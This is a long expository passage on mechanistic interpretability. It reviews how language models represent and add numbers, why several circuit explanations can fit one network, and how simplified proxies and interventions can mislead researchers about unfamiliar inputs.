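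The researchers classified 91% of the most important units as heuristics of this sort. The criterion was fairly loose, since a unit qualified if its activity pattern overlapped with the heuristic's by more than 60%. They also selected sums that the models had answered correctly, so the account explains the models' successes better than their failures.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more structure in three models, two of them also in the earlier study. In their account, a model represents a number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the one with period 10 its last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and they argue that the models add by combining the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, much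 as the clock does.

To test this, they gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced part of its internal state with a fitted helix for the correct number. This had about 86% of the effect of inserting the complete internal state from the correct sum, compared with 37% for a polynomial fit. The helix is therefore a good description of how GPT-J stores the numbers it adds. The helix fit worked less well on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and discarding the remainder, so the model probably stores numbers in other ways as well.

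*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

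The latest account again concerns how a model works out which month comes six months after August. Llama 3.1 8B seems to do this without counting through the months or rotating a circular representation of them.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The model arranges the months in a circle at the word "August", but they could not find that circle at the layer where the model combines the two numbers.

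Their main evidence comes from interchange interventions, which replace an internal state with the one produced by another input. They inserted part of the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, and it never answered with a month. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the inserted state still led to the correct sum, in this example 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, in this example June.

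Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's units. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group computes the answer on its own circle.

These accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues treat a unit that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as part of the circle with period 10. The orderly groups that Feucht and colleagues found make "bag" seem the wrong word, at least for that layer of that model. But an orderly set of circles for numbers up to 100 is not a method for adding numbers of any length.

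### What the accounts predict for longer numbers

The four circles in the helix all repeat every 100, so 25 and 125 have the same position on every circle and differ only on the line. If a model relied on this helix for larger numbers, we would expect it to get the last two digits right more often than the hundreds. One sign of this is that the model sometimes answered 114 when Feucht and colleagues inserted the state for a sum of 14. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix only on sums of numbers below 100.

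Heuristics based on ranges should fail more unevenly. A unit for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with an answer in the billions, and a model may have no units for ranges that were rare in its training data. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku have a different limit, because knowing the last digit settles the answer only if the rough estimate is off by less than 5. Estimating that closely is easy for two-digit numbers, but for twenty-digit numbers the estimate would have to be almost exact.

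A model could get round all of this by splitting long numbers into short pieces and adding them one at a time, but it would then have to deal with carrying. This is hard for a model that writes its answer from left to right:

123,456,789 + 876,543,210 = 999,999,999
123,456,789 + 876,543,211 = 1,000,000,000

Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, including the first one the model has to write. None of the four accounts describes how a carry gets from one token to another. They therefore give no reason to expect correct answers to long sums, but they don't rule them out, because a model might have another mechanism that nobody has looked for.

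### Accuracy beyond the trained lengths

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several small models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of sums that three of the models got exactly right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
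| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

They also tried giving models a better representation of numbers, using circles much like those in the helix, along with extra training signals about digits and carries. In Llama-3.2-1B, a simple test could then read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7%, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy on numbers one or two digits longer than in training rose to 26.7%, but with three or four extra digits it was still only 0.1%. So a model can have a good circular representation of numbers and still be unable to add longer ones.

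Length also mattered when Barman and colleagues put an explicit rule for addition in the prompt, as described earlier. At each step, the models had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, and remove those last digits from the two numbers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to zero.

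The earlier figure for Qwen3-32B, 24 correct executions among 90 correct five-digit sums, may be too high. The paper's appendix mentions that a more lenient scoring method found no correct executions, which seems inconsistent with that figure. The model's answers also often had little to do with its steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, its steps gave 0 for every digit and implied a total of 100,000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96,460. Across all lengths, its carries were right in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry.

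The rule still seems to have helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 26% right when asked only for the answer, 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way, and 39% when given the rule. It removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, and copying out the shrinking numbers may have helped it keep the columns lined up.

### Slips, limits and missing rules

Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not acquired the rule for addition. They accept that a system with the rule might do worse on long sums because of limits on its memory or precision. But they expect such a system's accuracy to decline gradually, and they say the models' accuracy falls abruptly.

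Qwen3-32B's accuracy falls on longer sums roughly as it would for a person who knows how to add but is a little careless. Suppose she slips in a fixed share of columns. If she gets 90% of five-digit sums right, she slips in about 2% of columns. She should then get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right, because they have seven times as many columns, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of 50-digit sums. Qwen3-32B scored 39% and 28%. These scores are slightly lower, but with only 100 sums at each length, the difference could easily be chance.

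The other results don't fit this explanation. The same calculation predicts that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct should get about 25% of sums right at 35 digits, but the model got none right. Lucie-7B's fall from 98.6% to 13.6% is even harder to explain by slips, because a system that rarely makes a mistake in the first thirty columns should do almost as well with one or two more.

Even a sharp drop in accuracy on longer numbers doesn't show that the rule is missing. Most people would fail every time if they had to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, though they have learned to add. Lucie-7B never added a 31-digit number during its training on sums, so it may have had no reliable way to keep track of the extra column. Another small model did better on slightly longer sums when given a signal marking each digit's column, which suggests that lining up the digits is a large part of the problem.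 Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of longer numbers don't fully separate the ability to represent a long number from the ability to add it.

The evidence is stronger on whether Qwen3-32B followed the rule in the prompt. Someone who gets half the carries wrong but writes down the correct total must have found the total in some other way. The network's actual method could still be a form of column addition, done internally with a slip in 2% of columns, or it could be one that works only for moderately long numbers. The wrong answers might help to decide between these. A slip in one column usually leaves most of the other digits correct, whereas a method applied to numbers too long for it may produce an answer of the wrong length. The published scores don't distinguish the two kinds of error.

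Barman and colleagues also say that the plus and quus problem predicts the collapse. This seems mistaken, because Kripke's sceptic makes no prediction about anyone's future answers. His argument would be just as strong if every model added perfectly at every length. The collapse does show that these models' outputs don't match addition. But the wrong outputs could be slips in adding or correct results of some other rule, and mistakes raise the same difficulty for dispositional theories of meaning.

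The experiments covered only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Stronger systems would probably do better, especially if they could check their work or run a program. But if a system passes the sum to a calculator, a correct answer to a 35-digit problem shows that it recognised an addition problem and copied the numbers accurately, not whether the network itself has a procedure for adding them.

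## Why one network supports several mechanistic explanations

Clock and pizza networks add in different ways, and researchers can distinguish them by examining their internals. But several explanations can also fit a single network, even when it has only a few units and researchers can check every candidate explanation.

### Circuits and mappings

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network computes it with four units, each of which passes on its result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

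d₁ = x − y
d₂ = y − x
s = x + y
t = x + y − 1
output = d₁ + d₂ + s − 2t

The network answers yes if the output is above 0.5.

| x, y | d₁ | d₂ | s | t | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

If a researcher ablates s and t by holding them at zero, the output becomes d₁ + d₂. This is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so none of the answers change. They don't change if she ablates d₁ and d₂ instead, because s − 2t also gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. A circuit's error measures how often its answer differs from the whole network's:

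circuit error = inputs where circuit and network disagree ÷ inputs tested

Both circuits have zero error, and they share no units. Six of the 16 ways to choose which units to keep give a perfect circuit.

A circuit specifies which units matter but not what they do, so a mechanistic explanation also includes an algorithm and a mapping. The mapping assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the network and translates that part's activations into the values the step can take. In the circuit with d₁ and d₂, we can map d₁ to "only x is 1" and d₂ to "only y is 1", and the answer is yes if either statement is true. In the circuit with s and t, we can map s to "at least one input is 1" and t to "both are 1", and the answer is yes if the first statement is true and the second is false.

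A single circuit can have several interpretations. Since d₁ and d₂ are never active together, the final step in their circuit could be "either statement is true" or "exactly one statement is true". We could also let an active unit stand for "false" instead of "true" and adjust the final step to match. Each of the two units can be read in two ways, which gives four combinations, and each combination allows two final steps, so the circuit has eight interpretations.

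Researchers look for explanations in two orders. Some find a circuit with low error and then work out what its parts do, as Nikankin and colleagues did with the heuristics for arithmetic. Others start with an algorithm that would solve the task and search for parts of the network that carry it out. They test each proposed match with interchange interventions, the swaps of internal states that Feucht and colleagues used on sums and months. The researcher makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm and checks whether their answers agree. The result is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

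IIA = swaps where network and algorithm agree ÷ swaps tried

If d₁ means "only x is 1", the network and the algorithm agree on 13 of the 16 pairs of inputs, an IIA of 81%. They disagree, for example, when the network runs on 1 and 0 but d₁ gets the value it has for 0 and 0, which is zero. Neither of the algorithm's two statements is then true, so its output is no. But s is still 1, so the network outputs 1, which means yes. The IIA is 88% for s as "at least one input is 1" and 100% for t as "both are 1".

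So the swaps favour the algorithm with s and t, although both circuits had zero error. They can also show whether the other circuit's final step is "either" or "exactly one". If we run that circuit on 0 and 1 but give d₁ its value from 1 and 0, both of its units are active and it answers yes, which fits only "either". Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network when every swap on the algorithm's steps has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Neither of these algorithms quite qualifies, because the network uses all four units.

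### Counting the explanations

Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR and checked every possible explanation of them. One XOR network had 85 circuits with zero error, each with 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Starting from algorithms did not give a unique explanation either. They tested two rival algorithms for XOR and found 159 minimal mappings, which use no more of the network than they need, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so interchange interventions could not distinguish between them.

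The figure of 45,500 probably overstates how much the explanations differ. If it includes readings in which an active unit stands for "false" instead of "true", many of the explanations differ only in their labels. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with an unnecessary part added, like four of the six perfect circuits in the network above. But the rival algorithms differ in more than labels, since they break the task into different steps.

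Larger networks had more explanations, partly because each extra unit doubles the number of ways to choose which units to keep, from 16 with four units to about a million with twenty. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more functions at once, presumably because fewer of its units were spare. They also found more than one explanation for a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These results are hard to extrapolate to a large language model, which has vastly more units but also has to do vastly more with them, and whose circuits nobody could count.

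### Whether the rivals differ on new inputs

XOR has only four proper inputs, but the units in these networks accept any numbers. If two perfect circuits also agreed on all other inputs, the choice between them would matter less to someone who only wanted to predict the network. The two circuits in the four-unit network disagree as soon as the inputs get larger:

| x, y | d₁ and d₂ only | s and t only | Whole network |
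|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 (yes) | 0 (no) | 2 (yes) |
| 3, 1 | 2 (yes) | −2 (no) | 0 (no) |

Each circuit matches the network on one of these inputs and fails on the other. A researcher who chose either circuit after testing the four proper inputs would make a wrong prediction.

In trained networks, this seems to depend on the training. In a follow-up to Méloux and colleagues, researchers trained XOR networks with two hidden layers of two units each and again found several perfect circuits, many of which did not contain one another. They trained one network with random noise added to its inputs, so that it saw values near 0 and 1 as well as the exact numbers. They then tested its two best circuits on noisy inputs and on much larger ones, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1. Both circuits matched the network fairly well, and the researchers could not tell which was better.

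In another network, trained with almost no noise, the best circuits behaved very differently from one another away from the four training inputs. One coped better with noise and another did better on large inputs, so their ranking depended on the test. Without noise, nothing in the training data constrained the network's answers between and beyond the four inputs, and there was even less reason to expect a circuit to match them. This is only a toy experiment, but it suggests that rival explanations are most likely to disagree where the training data did not determine the network's own rule.

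### Mappings that do the computing

In the four-unit network, each step of the algorithm had its own unit. This is rare in larger networks, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things and information about one thing may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore let the mapping transform the activations before it assigns them to steps. An invertible function φ turns a layer's list of activations into a new list of the same length, in which some of the numbers represent each step. To swap a step, the researcher applies φ to the activations from both inputs, exchanges the numbers for that step, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the network continue.

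A method called distributed alignment search trains φ, with the network's weights held fixed, until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Researchers normally require φ to be linear, which in practice means something like a rotation. For example, φ might replace two activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so that each new number depends on both units. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without this restriction.

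They proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between states that real inputs produce. The proof needs some further conditions, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable for real networks:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as with all finite pieces of text.
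- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the proof turns φ into a lookup table. Because each state identifies the input that produced it, φ can label the state with the values the algorithm would compute at each step for that input. After a swap, the labels may form a combination that no single input produces. The inverse of φ can then map that combination to a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. We learn nothing about how the network works from such a mapping, since φ already contains everything the algorithm would do.

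The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm recorded the order of the names in one intermediate step, then chose a name accordingly. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Even with random weights, before any training, a non-linear φ reached an IIA of 100% at every size.

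The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer network as φ, IIA was nearly perfect throughout training. With a linear φ, IIA started low and rose with the model's accuracy. A smaller network judged whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that both pairs contained equal inputs or both contained unequal ones. With a linear φ, this network matched the algorithm well in the early layers and badly in the third. The difference between layers vanished when φ was non-linear, though researchers could have taken it as evidence of where the network did the comparison.

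Sutter and colleagues did not always find a perfect mapping in practice. One algorithm for the equality task copied the first input and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of φ, no better than guessing. They attribute this to a φ that was too small, since the first input seemed to be recoverable from the activations. IIA was also low when they trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The mapping had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so it had not just memorised the training sentences, but it still depended on those names.

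### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's answer

Philosophers faced a similar problem earlier when they asked what makes a physical object run a program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that on a loose enough definition, every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, which is a simple program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose one automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms keep moving and its surroundings keep affecting it. Call its states over seven minutes r₁ to r₇. If we count r₁, r₃, r₅ and r₇ as state A, and r₂, r₄ and r₆ as state B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. We can match the rock to any other automaton by grouping its states differently.

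David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that this grouping covers only what the rock happened to do. A rock that ran the program would also have moved from A to B if it had entered A in some other way, and nothing about the rock ensures that. But he found this requirement too weak, because if an object contains a reliable clock and a dial with many settings, we can still group its states to meet the requirement for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers therefore considered programs whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program requires, whatever combination of states they are in. An ordinary rock would not meet this condition for a complex program.

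Causal abstraction already includes much of this answer. An interchange intervention tests what the network would do if one step had a different value, a kind of counterfactual that Putnam's grouping leaves out. In the four-unit network, each step also had its own unit, as Chalmers requires. With an unrestricted transformation φ, the steps still have separate numbers, but each number can depend in any way on every activation in the layer. Almost any algorithm then fits again, despite the requirement of separate parts.

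Applying Chalmers's condition to networks by requiring every step to have its own units would exclude some of the best-supported explanations, including the clock, because a network can spread one coordinate of a circle over many units. A suitable condition would have to allow harmless changes of coordinates without allowing φ to solve the task. A rotation seems harmless and a lookup table clearly isn't, but many functions lie in between. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide how complex φ may be.

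### Restricting the mappings

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, this made IIA follow the model's own ability, as we would expect if the mapping revealed the model's computation. However, the IIA of a linear φ was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so φ may also have learned part of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in models that add. A researcher who allows only linear mappings can't use the results to show that information is stored linearly, because she assumed it.

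Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself. Some researchers checked how well a probe could learn meaningless labels, and others measured how accuracy changed with the probe's complexity. Neither approach settled at what point a probe stops reading the property and starts computing it.

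The test with new names seems to me a better guide than complexity alone, because a mapping should predict new cases, and a lookup table works only for the entries it contains. If φ still predicts the effects of swaps on names, sentences or numbers unlike any in its training, it probably captures something that the network uses. This makes rival mappings less likely but doesn't rule them out, since two mappings could both work for new names and differ on something else.

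### Preferring the smallest circuit

Another remedy is to choose the explanation that uses the fewest parts. This rules out circuits with useless additions, but more than one circuit may remain. In the four-unit network, the two smallest perfect circuits have two units each and share none. In the follow-up experiments, some perfect circuits had the same units and the same number of connections, but connected the units differently. Finding the smallest circuit can also be intractable in larger networks, as Adolfi and colleagues showed.

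A more serious objection is that the network may not be sparse. If it has two ways to compute XOR and uses both, an explanation that mentions only one is too simple. The units it leaves out don't affect the answers on the four proper inputs, but they do affect the network's answer for the inputs 3 and 1. Preferring small circuits is sensible when the extra parts do nothing on any input, but that is hard to know from the inputs tested.

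### Demanding several criteria at once

The follow-up researchers separated their two best circuits by running the network on two inputs with different answers and transplanting activations from one run into the other. Transplanting only the circuit's activations tested whether the circuit was enough to carry the answer, and transplanting all the other activations tested whether the rest of the network could carry it too. Many circuits passed the first test, but only one had the best scores on the second. However, several versions of that circuit with different connections tied for first place, and extreme changes to units outside a circuit had upset the predictions of every circuit they tested.

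Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose that an explanation should meet four requirements. The explanation must have a step for each component of the network, such as a layer, and a translation between activations and the values the steps use. First, each step must give the right result when it starts from what the network has computed so far. Second, the steps up to that point must also give the right result when they run in sequence from the original input. Third and fourth, the network's final output must stay the same if researchers put the explanation's result for one step, or for a whole sequence of steps, back into the network.

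The requirements cover sequences as well as single steps because small errors can add up. If an explanation has ten steps and each goes wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on 10% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues tested the individual components of their clock explanation but didn't test the sequences in this way.

They applied the requirements to a small transformer that had learned to solve switch puzzles with ten two-part conditions and up to five switches. The network was right on 99.76% of new puzzles. According to their explanation, its first layer reads the conditions and its second layer tests different combinations of switch settings, of which there are at most 32. They report evidence that this explanation meets all four requirements.

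These requirements are stricter than a low circuit error, since an explanation has to match the network's intermediate results as well as its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that a network's internal computation is itself an explanation of its behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the steps of that computation. On this view, an explanation can be right or wrong even when several pass the available tests. That seems correct, but the comparison still needs a way to translate between activations and the steps of an algorithm, and a translation that is too flexible brings back the lookup table problem.

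Palumbo and colleagues describe their requirements as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, the requirements apply only to inputs from a chosen distribution, so an explanation can meet them while leaving out a part of the network that matters only for other inputs.

Some earlier criteria don't depend on translating activations into an algorithm. In a 2023 study of a similar task with names, Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by its faithfulness, minimality (whether it contains unnecessary parts) and completeness (whether it leaves out relevant ones). *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* notes that checking the last two involves searching through other possible circuits, and proposes statistical tests for similar criteria that avoid this search. These tests are easier to run on large models, but without examining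 other circuits, researchers can't tell whether another one would also pass.

### Accepting more than one explanation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists explain an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and no level is the only real one. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a process with many steps in another. Williams and colleagues think we should judge decompositions of a network similarly, by how well they help people understand cause and effect in the network, predict what it will do and change it. Different decompositions could then be best for different purposes.

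This approach works well when the explanations are compatible. Describing the clock network as "placing numbers on circles and adding angles" doesn't contradict listing the formula for each unit. The same goes for two interpretations of an XOR circuit that differ only in whether an active unit means "true" or "false". There is no further fact that would make one of them right, and researchers can use either without losing anything.

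The comparison with biology doesn't extend to every case that Méloux and colleagues counted. A description of cells and a description of molecules can both be true because they concern different levels of the same organism. Two algorithms for XOR may concern the same level but divide the computation differently. If both predict the effect of every swap that anyone tries, there may be no practical reason to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that prediction and control could be enough when uniqueness isn't essential. But this depends on which swaps and inputs people have tried. Williams and colleagues themselves recommend examining edge cases and how a system breaks down, because different algorithms can fail in different ways, as the clock and the pizza do when two numbers are nearly opposite. In the four-unit network, the two circuits predict equally well until someone enters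 2 and 0 or 3 and 1, which shows that neither explains the whole network.

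## Why explanations fitted to familiar inputs fail on unfamiliar ones

The two XOR circuits matched their network on its four proper inputs and went wrong on larger ones. The same thing can happen in a network with a single hidden unit. Suppose it computes

f(x) = x − 2 × max(0, x − 56)

The hidden unit's activation is max(0, x − 56), so it is zero until the input passes 56, like the extra unit in the small adding network. Suppose the network was trained to return each whole number from 0 to 56 unchanged. It does this perfectly, and on those 57 inputs neither ablating the hidden unit nor performing an interchange intervention on it changes the output. A researcher would conclude that the network copies its input, but f(68) = 68 − 24 = 44.

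The weights again show the problem without a test on a larger number. The unit's outgoing weight is −2, so the graph's slope changes from 1 to −1 at 56.

### Evidence from activations and evidence from weights

Recorded activations, ablations and interchange interventions show how parts of a network behave on a sample of inputs. A researcher who applies the results to other inputs has to assume that those parts function the same way there. A conclusion that follows from all the network's weights, such as the accuracy guarantees that Gross and colleagues proved, doesn't need this assumption because the weights are the same for every input.

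Predicting the network's behaviour requires reading all its weights together. Suppose we add a second hidden unit that also computes max(0, x − 56) but has an outgoing weight of +2. The two units cancel, and the network now copies every number correctly. The first unit's weights haven't changed, so someone who read only those would wrongly predict a bend. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for transformers in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. Whichever single weight matrix a researcher chooses to inspect, two networks can have identical numbers in it and still compute different functions. They built these networks by deleting weights from large random ones, so the proof doesn't show that such cases are common after ordinary training.

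To study a large language model, researchers usually run a sample of inputs, use the activations to decide which parts matter, and then examine the weights of those parts. They would probably never examine the weights of a unit that was inactive on that sample.

### Simplified proxies in bracket networks

Researchers also simplify networks to make them easier to understand. For example, they might keep only the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, then study this simplified version in place of the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such simplified versions still match the original on unfamiliar inputs.

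The researchers trained small transformers on 200,000 sentences from bracket languages with 20 types of bracket. In these languages, every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type in the right order, so "[()]" is allowed and "[(])" is not. The nesting depth, which is the number of brackets open at a given point, was at most ten in the training sentences. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. These networks did this with attention in their second layer. Each position produces two lists of 32 numbers, a query and a key, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query.

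Friedman and colleagues built a simplified proxy for a network by collecting its keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and keeping only the directions in which they varied most. A proxy with only four of the 32 dimensions made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on sentences that had the same arrangement of opening and closing brackets as a training sentence but different bracket types. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the proxy diverged from it considerably. The original also got about 75% of predictions right on sentences with deeper nesting than any in training. A proxy with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Grouping the keys and queries into clusters and replacing each with its cluster's centre produced similar gaps.

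The four-dimensional proxy kept only coarse information about depth. One of the strongest directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which is often enough to identify the right bracket in a simple sentence. But after "( [ {", the first and third brackets both have odd depth, so parity alone cannot distinguish them. On new structures, the proxies tended to attend to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number, which fits this explanation.

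The result for new arrangements is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than it seems. Fifteen pairs of brackets can be arranged in about 9.7 million ways, so almost any long sentence has a new structure, even if it comes from the training distribution. Friedman and colleagues report that fresh sentences from that distribution gave nearly the same results as their longer sentences with new structures. The "familiar" set contained only sentences of at most 30 brackets. A researcher could therefore have found this failure with an ordinary random sample. The gap for deeper nesting is better evidence, because no sample from the training distribution would have included nesting that deep.

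### A proxy that did too well

One of the simplifications used no data. The second layer of these networks gives most of its attention to one bracket and spreads the rest over others. Friedman and colleagues replaced this with one-hot attention, which gives all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified network matched the original on familiar sentences and on new structures, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. A researcher who relied on it would therefore have expected the original to generalise better than it does.

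The original model often gave the right bracket more attention than any other bracket but still made a mistake, because the others together got too much. Suppose the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and six others get 10% each. One-hot attention raises the 40% to 100%, while in the original model 60% of the attention still goes to the wrong brackets. The spread-out attention was harmless on shallow sentences, so leaving it out of an explanation would have seemed reasonable.

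Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers on a more practical task, predicting the next character in Java functions, and tested them on three other programming languages, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time (a head is one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer) by cutting its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16. They counted only cases the original model got right. The effect was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function, such as a variable's name. In these cases, simplifying a single head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. This head seemed to work by finding an earlier occurrence of the same text and copying what came next.

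A researcher who saw 75% agreement would already know that something was missing, so this proxy is less misleading than the one that scored nearly 100% on familiar brackets. The gap was also smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the characters just before them. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in code written by people usually indicate which bracket comes next, so losing some precision about depth matters less.

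### Attention patterns that show little

Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can handle bracket strings of any length while attending equally to every earlier position. It doesn't need to attend to the latest unclosed bracket, although that is the natural way to solve a bracket language and earlier researchers had found transformers that did this.

A network can track which brackets are open by keeping a separate count for each type of bracket at each depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to its count and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. In "( [ ] {", the count for "[" at depth 2 rises to 1 and returns to zero, which leaves "(" open at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. The current depth is 2, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be "}". Attending equally to every position averages the contributions, which is enough to keep these counts. More generally, the network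 needs the contributions of each matched pair to cancel, and many attention patterns allow that.

Transformers trained on the same task can learn very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained transformers from 40 random starting points on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy. On one test string, the average difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20, on a scale where randomly generated patterns differ by 2.85. For networks without information about position, the average was 2.27. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers changed the architecture so that the first layer passed on only each bracket's type and depth.

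Networks trained in the usual way did much worse on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. In the networks with the restricted first layer, accuracy on the long strings was higher when matched pairs came closer to cancelling, and adding a training signal that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. Whether pairs cancel depends on the first layer's outputs and on several of the second layer's weight matrices, so it can't be determined from the attention pattern alone.

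### The dispute over dormant pathways

Interventions have an advantage over pictures of attention, because they change something and measure the effect. But they can also put a network into a state that no input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units:

h₁ = x
h₂ = 0
h₃ = x
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

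The output is always x. Changing h₁ never affects the output, so it is called causally disconnected. Changing h₂ could affect the output, but h₂ never varies, so it is called dormant. Only h₃ carries x from input to output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces part of its state with the corresponding part from a run on 5. She swaps the component along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase equally. This raises their sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if she had swapped h₃. She could conclude that h₁ and h₂ store the number, although neither contributes to the output in an ordinary run.

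Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, when it completed sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that recorded which name came first. In one layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, swapping such a direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Swapping the layer's whole state increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect of swapping the direction fell to 13.5%.

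For comparison, Makelov and colleagues ran the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. That direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the ignored part. They concluded that the residual-stream direction was faithful and that the other direction worked mainly by activating a dormant pathway, which they called an interpretability illusion.

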